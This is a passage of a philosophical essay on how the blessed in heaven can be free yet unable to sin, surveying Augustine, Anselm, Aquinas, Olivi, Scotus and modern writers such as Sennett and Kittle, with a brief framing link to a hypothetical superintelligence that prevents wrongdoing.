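# Freedom in Heaven Without the Power to Sin, and What It Implies for a Superintelligence That Prevents Wrongdoing

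## The puzzle of freedom without the power to sin

Christians have traditionally believed that the blessed, the people God saves to live with him forever in heaven, have free will but can no longer sin. These beliefs look hard to combine, because most people take free will to include being able to choose between good and evil, and someone who cannot sin cannot choose evil. Philosophers of religion call this the problem of heavenly freedom. Medieval theologians argued over it at length, and philosophers have returned to it in recent decades, partly because one of the best-known explanations of why God might permit evil on earth depends on the value of free choice.

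The blessed are supposed to be unable to sin, a condition theologians call impeccability. This is a stronger claim than that they never sin, since a shop assistant who has never taken money from the till may still be able to. Pawl and Timpe (2009) explain in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven* that impeccability rules out a second Fall, a repetition in heaven of the first human sin. They also show that the belief in impeccability is more firmly established than the belief that the blessed are free. They cite the theologian Simon Gaine, who says impeccability belongs to the orthodox idea of heaven "beyond any doubt", but they have found no general council of the Church that ruled on whether the blessed are free. A Christian who had to give up one of the two beliefs would probably depart less from official teaching by giving up freedom.

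### Augustine and Peter Lombard

Augustine, a North African bishop, gave the classic statement of both beliefs in *The City of God*, his early fifth-century defence of Christianity. In its closing chapter he argues that the blessed keep their free will even though sin no longer pleases them. Their will is "all the more truly free", he writes, because it has escaped the pleasure of sinning and takes unfailing pleasure in not sinning. In his account, Adam was able either to sin or not to sin, but the blessed have a last and superior freedom that leaves out the ability to sin. He says the first freedom suited people who had merit to earn, and the last suits people who are enjoying their reward.

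One of Augustine's two arguments for ranking the freedoms this way is a parallel with death. Adam was able not to die, whereas the blessed will be unable to die, and nobody thinks this makes them worse off. The parallel shows that losing an ability can be a gain, but not that it can make a person freer, which is the point in dispute.

Augustine also asks, "Are we to say that God Himself is not free because He cannot sin?" If God is free and cannot sin, then being unable to sin does not rule out freedom. But Augustine himself notes that God is unable to sin by nature, while the blessed receive this inability as a gift. Someone might therefore accept that a being whose goodness is entirely its own is free, and still doubt that a person whose goodness comes from someone else is free.

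Seven centuries later Peter Lombard, a theologian in Paris, took the same position in the *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook for centuries. One chapter heading in its second book is "That free will will be freer, when it will not be able to sin". Lombard's reason, in a passage quoted in Hagedorn's *Heavenly “Freedom” in Fourteenth-Century Voluntarism*, is that a choice is freer the more immune it is from sin and the more prone to good. He thinks that the good angels are already in this condition and choose the good spontaneously, without compulsion.

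Lombard also set out four states of human liberty, which the Jesuit theologian Bernard Lonergan summarised in his notes *Gratia operans*. In the earthly paradise people had no difficulty in doing good and no impulse to evil. After the Fall they cannot avoid sinning. Once redeemed, they can either commit or avoid the gravest sins. In heaven God's grace makes them unable to sin. On this account, people are freer the further they are from sin. The open choice between good and evil, which a modern reader would probably call the essence of free will, belongs to the middle of this sequence.

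The medieval philosopher Anselm of Canterbury, whom Hagedorn credits with a popular solution to the puzzle, defined freedom as the power to keep one's will upright. On this definition, the ability to sin is no part of freedom, so the blessed lose no freedom when they lose that ability. Most present-day philosophers start from choice instead, and stating their version of the problem requires some of their vocabulary.

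### Determinism, two views of freedom and the free will defence

Philosophers use "free will" to mean a capacity of rational beings to choose a course of action from among alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will*, most philosophers tie it closely to moral responsibility. They disagree about what free will requires, and above all about whether it could exist if determinism were true.

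Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Suppose a woman finds a wallet on a train and hands it in. If determinism is true, the state of the world a thousand years before her birth, together with the laws of nature, already settled that she would. Some theologians believe in a religious version, in which God's decrees settle everything that happens.

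One argument that this would leave her unfree is the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. Nobody has any say over what happened before their birth or over the laws of nature. If determinism is true, a person's acts are consequences of those two things, so nobody has any say over their own acts either. People who accept this reasoning and also believe that human beings act freely conclude that not all human choices are determined. Their view is called libertarianism, which is unrelated to the political movement of that name. For a libertarian, the woman on the train freely hands the wallet in if she might still have pocketed it with everything in her past exactly as it was.

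Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be both determined and free. For a compatibilist, whether a choice is free depends on how it came about. If the woman hands the wallet in because she cares about honesty, she acts freely, even if her upbringing made it certain that she would care and would act on it. She would not act freely if a guard had a gun on her or if someone had brainwashed her.

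Libertarianism is particularly important to Christians because of the free will defence, which replies to the charge that evil could not exist if there were an all-powerful and wholly good God. The most influential version is the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's, which Adams (1985) reduces to two claims in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*. The first is that it would be worth permitting some evil in order to have creatures who sometimes freely do right when they could have done wrong. The second is that it is possible that God could not have created a universe with such creatures without also getting some wrongdoing. For example, a father who locks his son in at ten o'clock makes sure the boy is at home, but the boy has not kept a promise to be home by ten. If the father wants him to keep such a promise, he has to leave the door open and risk the boy breaking it.

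Two features of the defence matter for heaven. First, Plantinga has to show only that God could have had such a reason, not that God did. Second, free people could all choose rightly every time without contradiction, but on this account God cannot guarantee that they will, because the outcome depends on their choices. The defence therefore needs libertarian freedom. If determined choices could be free, God could have given everyone free will and settled in advance that they would always use it well.

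Plantinga calls the freedom in question significant freedom. He counts an action as morally significant for someone at a particular moment when either doing it or leaving it undone would be wrong, and the alternative would be right. A person is significantly free when she is free with respect to such an action. Someone deciding whether to lie to a friend about a broken vase is significantly free. Someone choosing between two decent jobs is not, if neither would be wrong to take, even though that choice may be far more important. By this definition, the blessed are not significantly free, because they have no wrong option within their power. Philosophers still argue over whether Plantinga needed so strong a notion. Cowan (2021), in *Let's Play GOLF!*, argues against the claim that free creatures must be capable of moral evil in order to do moral good, and concludes that the free will defence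 is dead.

### Sennett's dilemma

Anyone who accepts the free will defence and also believes in the traditional heaven seems committed to two conflicting claims. Tamburro (2014) states them in *The Free Actions of Glorified Saints*: God cannot prevent sin without destroying free will, and in heaven God prevents sin without destroying free will. Sennett (1999) had already presented the problem as a dilemma in *Is There Freedom in Heaven?*, arguing that the believer is in difficulty whether the answer is yes or no.

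According to the free will defence, no place can both contain free people and be guaranteed to have no evil. So if the blessed are free, either evil is possible in heaven or the free will defence is wrong.

Could a believer simply accept that evil is possible there, and add that it never happens? Sennett thinks not, for two reasons. Heaven would then owe its purity to the fortunate choices of its inhabitants, when Christians have always said that it owes its purity to the direct presence of God. And it would always be in danger, because on any day any one of the blessed could spoil it. (Sennett adds in a note that the exact requirement is a little weaker than the strict impossibility of evil in heaven. It must not be within the power of anyone there other than God to bring evil about.)

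If the blessed are free, the remaining option is to give up the free will defence. This is coherent, but Sennett regards the defence as arguably the most promising reply to the claim that God and evil cannot both exist, and he would give it up only as a last resort.

If the blessed are not free, Sennett sees two problems, the lesser of which concerns identity. Christians expect to be the same people in heaven that they were on earth, and whether a being is free seems to be a deep fact about what sort of being it is. This argument gives the belief in heavenly freedom some support, which no general council has provided, but the argument is not conclusive. People survive many deep changes, and a further argument would be needed to show that they could not survive losing their freedom.

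The more serious problem is again for the free will defence. Its defenders usually add that free will makes possible a moral good, which Sennett calls the freedom good, valuable enough to outweigh the evil that comes with it. If the blessed are not free, heaven lacks the freedom good, and God is apparently justified in withholding it there. But then it seems God could also have justifiably withheld it on earth, which would have prevented every cruelty that people have ever committed. If so, God is to blame for the evil. The defence therefore fails if the blessed are unfree, and it was already in danger of failing if they are free.

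An obvious reply is that heaven must lack some goods anyway, since there is no room for compassion where nobody suffers, or for sacrifice where nobody is in want. Sennett grants this. His problem is with the absence of the particular good whose value was supposed to excuse God for the evils of human history. If heaven is no worse without it, it is hard to maintain that this good was worth those evils.

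The defender has some possible replies. Sennett himself points out that the claim about the value of freedom is not strictly part of the defence's logical core. Its defenders use the claim to answer the objection that God should never have taken the risk. Someone who values earthly freedom chiefly for what it leads to can also accept its absence from heaven more easily than someone who thinks it valuable in itself.

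If, as compatibilists hold, a determined choice can be free, God could determine the blessed always to choose well, and they would be both free and sinless. Sennett, like Pawl and Timpe, objects that God could then have done the same on earth, so the free will defence fails. Pawl and Timpe reasonably concede that a compatibilist who has another answer to the problem of evil already has an answer to the problem of heaven. Sennett's own solution is that the blessed act from characters they formed on earth through undetermined choices.

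### Kittle's four problems

The traditional beliefs that people in heaven have free will and that they cannot sin do not by themselves contradict each other. *Some Problems of Heavenly Freedom* (Kittle, 2018) shows this with an example. Imagine someone in heaven who sometimes chooses between singing in the choir and playing the harp in it. She has genuine choices, so she has free will, and neither option is wrong, so choosing between them is compatible with her being unable to sin. Kittle argues that hardly anyone is satisfied by this because people also want the two beliefs to fit with some further commitment. He finds four such commitments, each with its own problem, and sees little reason to expect one solution to work for all of them.

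How to solve the puzzle depends largely on whether free will consists in having a choice. Kittle calls a view choice-based if it requires a person to have a choice about an action in order to do it freely. On other views, freedom might lie in doing what one wants, being drawn to the good without hindrance, or being the true source of one's actions. Both groups of views have libertarian and compatibilist supporters.

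**The problem from God's own freedom** begins with Augustine's thought that God is free and cannot sin. If the blessed come to share those perfections of God that creatures can share, and freedom is one of them, then the blessed are free. Perhaps God's freedom is a choice among good options, such as whether to create a world and which one. The blessed would then also choose among good options, but theirs, such as whether to play the harp or sing, look trivial beside God's. Or perhaps God's freedom consists in willing the highest good, which is God. The blessed will that same good, so their freedom is not trivial, but they seem to will it of necessity, and we need an explanation of why the necessity does not make them unfree. God is the source of the good that God wills and the blessed are not, which is the same gap between God's case and theirs that Augustine left open. The problem can arise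 for both libertarians and compatibilists, and it does not depend on the free will defence.

**The problem of praise** arises for anyone who thinks the blessed deserve credit for not sinning. If credit requires free will, and free will requires a choice, then people who cannot choose to sin can hardly earn credit for not sinning. Kittle does not find this problem very serious, because almost everyone who thinks free will requires a choice already accepts that people can be responsible for the later results of an earlier choice. A drunk driver, for example, is to blame for a crash even if he was too drunk to prevent it.

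**The problem of freely refraining** is harder. The requirement here is that the blessed avoid sin freely, not just that they deserve praise for avoiding it or are free in other matters. Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice does not meet it, because a person can deserve credit for an act that is not free when she does it. Kittle judges the problem fatal for people who think free will is only a matter of having a choice, since they could say that the blessed freely refrain from sin only by saying that the blessed are able to sin. But they need not accept the requirement. The best reason to accept it is its support in the tradition. Kittle reports that Timpe finds the idea in both Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, and Augustine's sentence about a will set free to take unfailing pleasure in not sinning does read that way.

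The two problems about avoiding sin arise for anyone who thinks freedom requires a choice, including compatibilists who think so. Kittle gives the example of John, who lies to Katy. According to classical compatibilists, John was able to tell the truth even though the past made it causally impossible for him to do so. By the same reasoning, the blessed in heaven are able to sin even if they are determined to do right. They never will sin, but they are not impeccable, that is, unable to sin. A compatibilist can avoid this result by denying that freedom requires a choice, but a libertarian can do the same, so Kittle concludes that compatibilism by itself does not solve the problems. This seems right to me, and it corrects the common impression that only libertarians face a puzzle here.

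**The problem from the free will defence** is expressed by Sennett's dilemma and is the only one of the four that depends on that defence. Kittle's statement of it also assumes that compatibilism is false, so it is a problem only for libertarians who use the defence. Kittle asks why having choices at one time should make evil possible, and be valuable enough to help justify that possibility, when having choices at a later time is supremely valuable and does not make evil possible.

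The difficulty of the question depends on how much weight the defender puts on free will. Kittle borrows Steven Cowan's distinction between strong and weak versions of the free will defence. On the strong version, free will is valuable enough in itself to justify the evil that results from it, so defenders must explain why heaven lacks it. On the weak version, free will is only a necessary condition of other goods that justify the evil. Defenders of this version can say that people must be free to choose evil on earth in order to have the freedom they have in heaven, but this raises the question of why God did not begin with heaven.

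If the blessed in heaven are free even though they cannot sin, then perhaps freedom does not require the power to do wrong. That bears on whether people on earth would lose their freedom if a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field, made it impossible for them to do wrong.

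## Seeing God as the reason the blessed cannot sin

One explanation of why the blessed cannot sin is that they see God, and nobody who saw how good God is could want to turn away. On this account, nothing outside them holds them back. Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century theologian, worked out this explanation in detail. It requires an idea of freedom that does not include the power to sin, and Anselm had already supplied one.

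### Anselm's definition of freedom

In *Anselm of Canterbury on Free Will*, an English version of Anselm's dialogue *De libertate arbitrii*, a student raises the common view that free will is the ability to sin or not to sin. The teacher replies that God and the good angels cannot sin, and that it would be impious to say they have no free will, so the ability to sin cannot be part of the definition. The student asks whether the free will of God and the angels might differ from ours. The teacher agrees that it does, but says the definition must be the same, just as "animal" has one definition although animals differ.

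Anselm's argument goes further than Augustine's question about God, because it gives a reason to treat God's case as evidence about ours. It will not persuade someone who thinks "free" means one thing when applied to God and another when applied to human beings, since Anselm offers little against that view beyond the comparison with "animal". It also does not close the gap Augustine left between God and the blessed, since Anselm ends the dialogue by distinguishing God's freedom, which God has from himself, from the freedom of angels and people, which they have from God.

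His second argument compares a will that cannot turn away from what is right with a will that can. The student thinks the second is freer, because it can go either way. The teacher asks whether someone who is as he ought to be, and cannot lose that state, is not freer than someone who can lose it and come to harm. The student agrees, probably too soon, because the argument has the same weakness as Augustine's parallel with death.

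Anselm argues that the first human beings had free will in order to keep the upright will God had given them. They did not have it to gain an upright will by their own efforts, since they already had one, or to abandon uprightness, since that is sin. He therefore defines freedom of will as "the capacity for preserving rectitude of the will for the sake of rectitude itself". A will has rectitude, or uprightness, when it wills what it ought to will. The words "for the sake of rectitude itself" exclude a witness who tells the truth only because someone is paying her, and a dog that loves its young merely by nature.

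A person can have this capacity without being in a position to use it. Someone with good eyes has the power to see a mountain even when no mountain is in front of him. In the same way, sinners who have lost their uprightness could still keep it if they had it, although only God can give it back. Klima, in *The Primal Choice*, points out that for Anselm an action may be free even if the person could not have acted otherwise. Some medieval thinkers, including the Franciscan Peter Olivi, objected to this account of freedom.

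Anselm's definition allows the blessed to be free, but it does not explain why they cannot sin. In the dialogue, he says only that after death the chosen hold their uprightness "inseparably". He hints at an explanation when he discusses a man who lies to save his life. If the man could see the eternal glory that would follow from telling the truth, and the torments that would follow from lying, he would find the strength to tell the truth. But he would be doing so for a reward, which falls short of keeping uprightness for its own sake. Sight is also decisive for Aquinas, but in his account the blessed see God, whom they love for God's own goodness.

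### How the vision of God rules out sin

Aquinas's explanation starts from his view of the will. According to *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism* (Hoffmann and Michon, 2017), he thinks of it as rational desire, which means desire for what the intellect judges to be good. Someone who cannot tolerate gluten may crave a beer and still rationally desire to avoid it. People do will bad things, but only because they take them to be good in some way, as an alcoholic may think of abstinence as bad and another drink as good.

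Most things look good in one respect and deficient in another, so a person can choose them or not. Happiness looks good in every respect, and nobody can fail to want it. For Aquinas, sin is possible because a person cannot will to be unhappy but can mistake something else, such as bodily pleasure, for true happiness and make it the goal of his life. He gives this argument in book 4, chapter 92 of the *Summa contra gentiles*, translated in abridged form as *Of God and His Creatures*, and concludes that nobody sins without some ignorance in the understanding.

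The blessed are not ignorant in this way, because they see God and see that their happiness lies in God. Aquinas argues that otherwise they would still long for something and so would not be blessed. Suppose a woman on earth cheats her brother out of an inheritance because she thinks the money will make her happy. In heaven she would have no motive to cheat him, because she would already have the happiness she wanted the money for and would know that cheating him was incompatible with it.

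Aquinas also compares the goal of life to the first principles of a science. A student can be wrong about a theorem until she has traced it back to the axioms, but not afterwards. Similarly, the will can go astray until it reaches its goal, but not after that.

The vision also has to be constant, as Aquinas says it is. Hoffmann and Michon report his view that people on earth can avoid each particular sin but cannot avoid sinning altogether, because nobody can pay attention all the time. The blessed have no such lapses if they always have God in view. The vision must also govern how they treat one another. *In the Beatific Vision, Both Freedom and Necessity* (Noia 2018) quotes Aquinas's claim that the will of someone who sees God's essence necessarily "loves whatever He loves". A person who sees God therefore could not go on hating her brother.

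The blessed still have choices to make, even though they cannot sin. Hoffmann and Michon draw on Aquinas's *De malo*, question 16, article 5, where he argues that free choice requires alternative means to an end, but that these need not include evil. The blessed have such alternatives. A good angel, for example, can presumably choose which other angel to speak to and what to talk about. Pawl and Timpe cite another passage, in the third part of the *Summa theologiae* (question 18, article 4), as affirming that the blessed are free.

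The most doubtful step is the claim that sin needs ignorance. Many people would say they have done things they knew were wrong. A harder case for Aquinas is the Christian belief that some angels sinned. Hoffmann, in *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*, stresses that these angels were supremely intelligent and had no ignorance, passions or bad habits to mislead them. On his reading of Aquinas, we cannot fully explain why some angels acted for an inadequate reason when others acted for an adequate one. If so, even outstanding knowledge does not prevent sin. A defender of Aquinas can reasonably reply that the fallen angels had not yet seen God when they sinned, and that seeing God is different from knowing a great deal. But then general remarks about sin and ignorance are not enough, because the argument requires seeing God to do something that no other knowledge does.

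### Inner necessity and compulsion

If the blessed cannot help loving God, their love might seem worth less. Aquinas answers this worry in chapter 138 of the third book of the same work, where he defends religious vows against people who thought them foolish. They argued that an act is more virtuous the more freely a person does it, and that someone under a vow has to do what she promised. In the fuller translation, *Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas replies that they misunderstand necessity. Compulsion makes a good act less valuable because it goes against the will, but necessity that comes from a person's own inclination makes the act more valuable because it makes her will tend more strongly towards the good. The more perfect her virtue, the less likely she is to fall short. Perfect virtue would make it necessary for her to act well, as it does for the blessed, and Aquinas says that this takes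 away neither their freedom nor the goodness of what they do.

He thinks this because he judges an act by the will it comes from. Suppose two nurses sit up all night with a frightened patient, one because her manager has threatened to sack her otherwise, and the other because she could not bear to go. The threat reduces the credit we give the first nurse, but few people would think less of the second for finding it unthinkable to leave. Hoffmann and Michon mention a similar example from the philosopher Susan Wolf, about a woman who jumps into the water as soon as she sees a child drowning. For the opposing view, they quote Mark Twain, who claimed to have higher principles than George Washington, who could not lie: "I can lie, but I won't."

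The second nurse does not quite match the blessed, though, because she could presumably still have left in some sense. Hoffmann and Michon point out that, for Aquinas, nobody in this life is virtuous enough to be wholly unable to sin. A good act is plausibly better when it comes from a firmer will, but it does not follow that it is better still, or even as good, when the person has no alternative.

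Hoffmann and Michon report, however, that Aquinas elsewhere denies people any merit for wanting happiness in general, since they want it by natural necessity. He also distinguishes praise, which people earn by choosing well on the way to their goal, from honour, which belongs to what is good in itself. He says that enjoying happiness deserves honour, so the blessed might deserve honour for loving God without deserving praise for it.

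The contrast between inclination and compulsion has a further difficulty. In *Of The Will*, part of the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas argues that compulsion is entirely opposed to the will, because to compel something is to move it against its inclination, and an act of will is itself an inclination. Someone can drag a man into church but can't force him to want to be there. This seems right, but it makes the contrast less useful, since every act of will then counts as uncompelled, whatever brought it about. The contrast shows that the blessed are not like prisoners, but it cannot show that they acquired their inclination in a way that leaves them free.

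### Was Aquinas a compatibilist?

Aquinas says the blessed love God freely although they cannot do otherwise. This sounds like compatibilism, and some readers do take him for a compatibilist. Big Questions Online's *What Does It Mean to Have Free Will?* argues that he is one because he thinks God causes every choice people make and they still choose freely. Aquinas's early critics complained that he made choices depend on judgements people do not control.

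Hoffmann and Michon disagree with both readings. They find two senses of freedom in Aquinas. In the broad sense, people will something freely if the willing comes from their own will. Only compulsion rules out this kind of freedom, and the blessed love God freely in this sense. In the narrow sense, which Aquinas calls *liberum arbitrium*, freedom is the power to choose between alternatives, and no choice that is free in this sense is necessary.

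Part of their evidence is the way Aquinas handles threats to free choice, such as God's foreknowledge. If God has always known that a man will steal a horse on Tuesday, it seems that the man cannot avoid stealing it. Aquinas answers that the theft is fixed in so far as God knows it, but the man can still avoid it. A compatibilist could instead accept that the theft is unavoidable and say that it is free anyway. Hoffmann and Michon find the same pattern in Aquinas's other discussions and infer that he would also refuse to say that a person's judgements determine her choices. They admit that this is an argument from silence, because Aquinas hardly discusses the threat from judgements.

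On Hoffmann and Michon's reading of Aquinas, a person deserves blame only if she could have done the right thing instead. She can deserve praise without having been able to do wrong, but she must have had some alternative, either at the time or earlier in the history of the act. The philosopher Eleonore Stump agrees that Aquinas thinks free choice requires alternatives, but she denies that he thinks moral responsibility does. She points to passages where he seems to allow that a sudden passion can make a sin unavoidable. Hoffmann and Michon answer that such a person could have prepared herself beforehand.

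I think they make a good case that Aquinas was not a compatibilist about choice, but the difficulty about heaven remains. On their reading, the blessed choose freely between good options, but their love of God is free only in the broad sense. This won't satisfy anyone who holds that people love God freely only if they had some choice about it. Justin Noia tries to find that choice in the past of the blessed.

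### Noia's version

Noia begins with an ambiguity in the claim that free people could have done otherwise. It may mean that they could have done otherwise at the moment of choice, or that they could have if they had made different free choices earlier. Someone who has spent years learning patience may now be unable to scream at a child, although she could have made different choices at twenty. Some libertarians require alternatives at the moment of choice, while others think earlier ones are enough. Noia places Aquinas in the second group.

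Pawl and Timpe also trace the freedom of the blessed to the characters they formed on earth. Noia objects that, on their account, someone with the wrong character could see God and fail to love him. He finds this very implausible, and thinks even a thoroughly vicious person would love God on seeing him. He argues that seeing God forces a choice, as a proposal of marriage does, because doing nothing amounts to refusing. People who have to choose, and have reasons for only one option, will take it, since choosing rationally means acting for a reason. Anyone who sees God has overwhelming reason to love him and no reason not to.

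One might doubt that last claim, since a proud man might refuse because he does not want to be anyone's subject. Noia would presumably reply that the man would see his mistake, because God satisfies every human desire. But this reply relies on Aquinas's view that all human beings have God as their final goal. Someone who does not share that view has much less reason to think that seeing God would win everybody over.

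Noia's claim also creates two problems for him. First, if everyone who sees God must love God, then nobody controls how they would respond, and libertarians think freedom requires control. Second, Noia assumes that God saves everyone he can. If God could save people just by showing himself to them, nobody could end up in hell, but Noia thinks Christians should at least allow that some people might.

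Noia solves both problems by arguing that nobody can see God without first consenting. The vision is a union with God and, like a marriage, needs an act of will from both sides. He cites Aquinas's statement that people must have an upright will before they can attain happiness, just as matter must be in the right condition to receive a form. The person consents by ceasing to resist God's grace, and could have gone on resisting. Noia compares this to one man pumping water through a hose while another holds a finger over the end and so decides whether the water comes out.

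This puts a free choice in the past, but Noia still has to explain why that choice makes the later, unavoidable love free. He tentatively offers two proposals. The first is that people who accept God's grace adopt a policy of loving God above everything, so their love in heaven is what they were aiming at all along. The second, which he prefers, is that the blessed continue in heaven the same act of love they were freely performing when they died. He imagines Jones, who freely sets out to drive to Washington. Once Jones has left, someone stands ready to make him finish the drive if he tries to give up. The whole drive is still a single act that Jones freely began.

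The second proposal is hard to accept as it stands. Nobody interferes with Jones unless he wavers, whereas the vision, as Noia acknowledges, makes the love of the blessed necessary. Suppose a man freely starts singing at a party and a hypnotist then makes him unable to stop. He is still singing the same song, but singing the first verse freely does not make the last verse free. Noia could answer that the hypnotist manipulates the singer, while God only shows the blessed the truth. That difference is important, but it means that the truth of what they see is what matters, and saying that they are continuing the same act adds little.

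### What the person contributes

If seeing God is enough to make anyone good, it is unclear what the blessed have contributed to their own goodness. On Noia's account, they contribute their consent. He says they need not have developed a virtuous character, and mentions the thief crucified beside Jesus, who repented just before he died. Once in heaven, the thief is as unable to sin as someone who spent sixty years caring for the sick, and for the same reason. This will not trouble Christians who regard goodness in heaven as a gift, but it is more awkward for those who want the blessed to deserve credit for not sinning. Noia leaves open whether the blessed deserve any praise for loving God.

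Aquinas gives earthly life a larger part, because he thinks death itself fixes the will. The chapter of *Of God and His Creatures* on purgatory, where some of the saved are purified before entering heaven, says that souls there also cannot turn away from God, although they have not yet reached happiness. They died loving God as their final goal, and they keep that goal. *The Soul's Immutability After Death*, a summary of Aquinas's teaching, explains that changes in the body alter what the soul is disposed to want, so a soul without a body no longer changes in this way.

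On this view, people have a real part in what they become, since each keeps the goal they had when they died. But if souls in purgatory cannot turn away from God even before they see him, seeing him cannot be the only reason the blessed cannot turn away. Perhaps death fixes only a person's basic direction, and seeing God is needed to rule out every lesser fault.

Noia's account depends on whether God could show himself to someone who had not consented. Suppose God did this to a murderer who was still resisting him. If Noia is right about the effect of the vision, the murderer would immediately love God and could never sin again. By Aquinas's standard nobody would have compelled the murderer, because he would love God by the inclination of his own will, yet he would have had no say in acquiring that inclination. If he would be unfree, the freedom of the blessed must come from something that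 happened before they saw God, and if he would be free, we need an explanation of why God does not show himself to everyone from the start.

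## God holding the will back from sin

Anselm and Aquinas could call the blessed free because neither counted the power to sin as part of freedom. Peter John Olivi, a Franciscan friar who died in 1298, thought they were wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter John Olivi* says he is probably best known for his psychological theories, especially his voluntarist account of free will. The voluntarists were medieval thinkers, many of them Franciscans, who believed that freedom lies in the will rather than in reason and that a person can choose against her own best judgement. This makes Aquinas's explanation of heaven hard to accept, because if a woman can see what she ought to do and still refuse, seeing God does not guarantee that she will go on loving him. Something else has to keep her from sin, and the voluntarists usually said that God does it directly.

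### Olivi's case against Anselm

In Question 41 of his *Summa*, Olivi asks whether the power to sin is part of human and angelic freedom. Bonnie Kent notes in Peking University's *Freedom and Responsibility in Medieval Thought* (2012) that several eminent theologians, including Aquinas and the Franciscan Bonaventure, had already discussed the question and found a way to agree with Anselm. Olivi rejected Anselm's view outright, and his main target was Anselm's dialogue on free will.

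Olivi's central complaint is about blame. Anselm had to explain how Adam could sin by a free choice if the power to sin is no part of freedom. He answered that Adam sinned through his power of choice, which was free, but not through what made it free, his power not to sin. Similarly, a surgeon who drops a tray drops it with skilled hands, but not through her skill. Olivi replies that sinners would then not sin freely. According to Hagedorn, he concludes that devils and the damned would do nothing freely, and that only virtuous words and deeds would come from our free choice as such. If people are responsible only for what they do freely, nobody would be to blame for any sin.

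Anselm might avoid the absurd conclusion. Kent has never found him saying in his surviving works that someone sins freely, only that people sin of their own accord. Anselm could therefore hold that people deserve blame for whatever they do of their own accord, whether or not it is free in his special sense. But people care about freedom largely because they want to know when someone is responsible, and Anselm's definition would no longer help them with that.

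Olivi adds the case of someone who goes for a walk with neither a good nor a bad motive. She is surely exercising her freedom, yet she is not preserving an upright will for its own sake. The example suggests that Anselm's definition is too narrow, but it does not show that freedom includes the power to sin. A supporter of Anselm could widen the definition to include choices between harmless options and still exclude the power to sin.

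Olivi also rejects Anselm's comparison between "free" and "animal". He answers that a word needs a single definition only where people use it in exactly the same sense, and that there is no reason to assume they do so when they call God and creatures free. Even if God's freedom and ours have something in common, ours may have a further feature, just as being a horse involves more than being an animal. For Olivi, that feature is the power to sin.

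Anselm's other argument was that a will that cannot go wrong is freer than one that can. Olivi accepts this for a being whose nature makes it unable to go wrong, but only God is like that. The blessed are still capable of sinning by nature, whatever gifts God adds. In Olivi's view, even God could not make a free creature that was by nature unable to sin.

Olivi calls this power a "great and noble" feature of created freedom, though he grants that it involves the defect by which creatures fall short of God. *Le mal moral et la liberté selon Pierre Olivi* (2023), an article in French on the dispute, presents this positive view of the capacity to sin as what makes his argument philosophically interesting. Kent describes how Olivi even drew support from Aristotle, whom he often attacked. Where Aristotle writes that the origins of good and bad actions are "in us", Olivi repeatedly inserts "that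 is, in our free power".

Hagedorn says that Olivi broke new ground here. Schumacher (2023), in *Kant's Theory of Radical Evil and its Franciscan Forebears*, finds an earlier departure from Augustine among the followers of Alexander of Hales in the early thirteenth century, who thought that the will could choose between good and evil as equally legitimate options. Both claims may be true, because someone can believe that people freely choose between good and evil without believing that every creature needs that choice to be free.

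### The power that remains in the blessed

If the power to sin is essential to created freedom, then the blessed can be free only if they still have it. In question 40 Olivi tries to reconcile this with their impeccability by distinguishing a remote power to sin from a proximate one. Every created will has the remote power, simply because it is a created will. A person has the proximate power when her will is also disposed to evil, or easily moves towards it. Similarly, someone who has been vegetarian for forty years can still chew and digest a steak, but she is not at all disposed to eat one.

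Olivi thinks that in heaven God takes away the readiness to sin by giving the blessed a habit of grace, but leaves their remote power to sin intact. A habit here is a lasting disposition, such as patience, that makes some acts come easily.

This may not make sin impossible. Kent takes Olivi to mean that God's grace ensures that the blessed cannot use the power they still have. Hagedorn takes the habit to make sin difficult and unlikely, so that strictly speaking the blessed can still sin, just as the vegetarian may one day eat a steak. If Hagedorn is right, Olivi gives up part of the belief that the blessed cannot sin. If Kent is right, Olivi keeps that belief, but he has to explain how a disposition can rule out sin rather than only make it unlikely.

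Olivi is also guarded about whether the blessed are freer than we are. He grants that they are, because of what God has added to them, but Hagedorn thinks he is then using "free" in a different sense, to mean the gift of grace and not the power of choice. Kent notes that he calls heaven nobler than our present state in one respect and less noble in another, and avoids saying which is freer. She suggests that he may have been reluctant to admit that heaven will not make people freer, because he thought they love their freedom more than anything else God could create.

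A later passage, in question 57, gives a different impression. Olivi says that the blessed love God so strongly that the idea of offending him is repugnant to them, and that they can no longer choose between meritorious and sinful acts. In his view they are still free, because freedom requires only that the will move itself. Kent thinks this further explains the earlier view. Hagedorn thinks it sounds more like Anselm and Aquinas, and he leaves open whether Olivi can hold both positions. Some inconsistency would not be surprising, since Kent says that Olivi wrote the questions over about twenty years and compiled them near the end of his life.

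On the later view, sinners on earth and the blessed in heaven both move themselves. This is a great advantage, because it means the sinners are to blame and the blessed are free. But it is hard to be sure that the blessed still move themselves when God has given them a love strong enough to rule out every alternative.

### Why Scotus thinks seeing God is not enough

Church authorities condemned Olivi's works for reasons unrelated to free will, and widely prohibited reading or citing them. Hagedorn reports that many thinkers still quietly adopted his claim that creatures cannot be free without the power to sin. One of them was the Franciscan John Duns Scotus, who died in 1308.

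Duns Scotus, in *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4*, asks whether people must enjoy their final end once they have grasped it. He describes a view close to Aquinas's, on which anyone who sees God clearly necessarily enjoys him. People who hold this view add that not even God could give someone such a vision without the enjoyment.

Scotus's first arguments against necessity concern a simpler case, in which a person has only a vague idea of happiness. A stone that has to fall when nothing is in its way will also push aside whatever is holding it up, if it can. If people had to want happiness in the same way, they would have to remove anything that stopped them from wanting it. One thing that stops them is not thinking about it, and since they can keep their minds on happiness, they would never let their minds wander from it. But people evidently do let their minds wander, so they do not want happiness by necessity.

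According to *Relacionalidad y trascendencia de la libertad en el pensamiento de Duns Escoto* (Buch 2023), Scotus holds that a person can always will something or not will it, even when it is the final end and she sees it clearly. The argument about wandering minds does not establish this, because Aquinas thinks the blessed always have God in view. But the same question in the *Ordinatio* contains a more general argument. A person wills an end and the means to it with the same power, and one power has one way of acting. She wills the means freely, so she must will the end freely too. A follower of Aquinas would presumably reply that one power can act in more than one way, and that we want some things by necessity and choose others.

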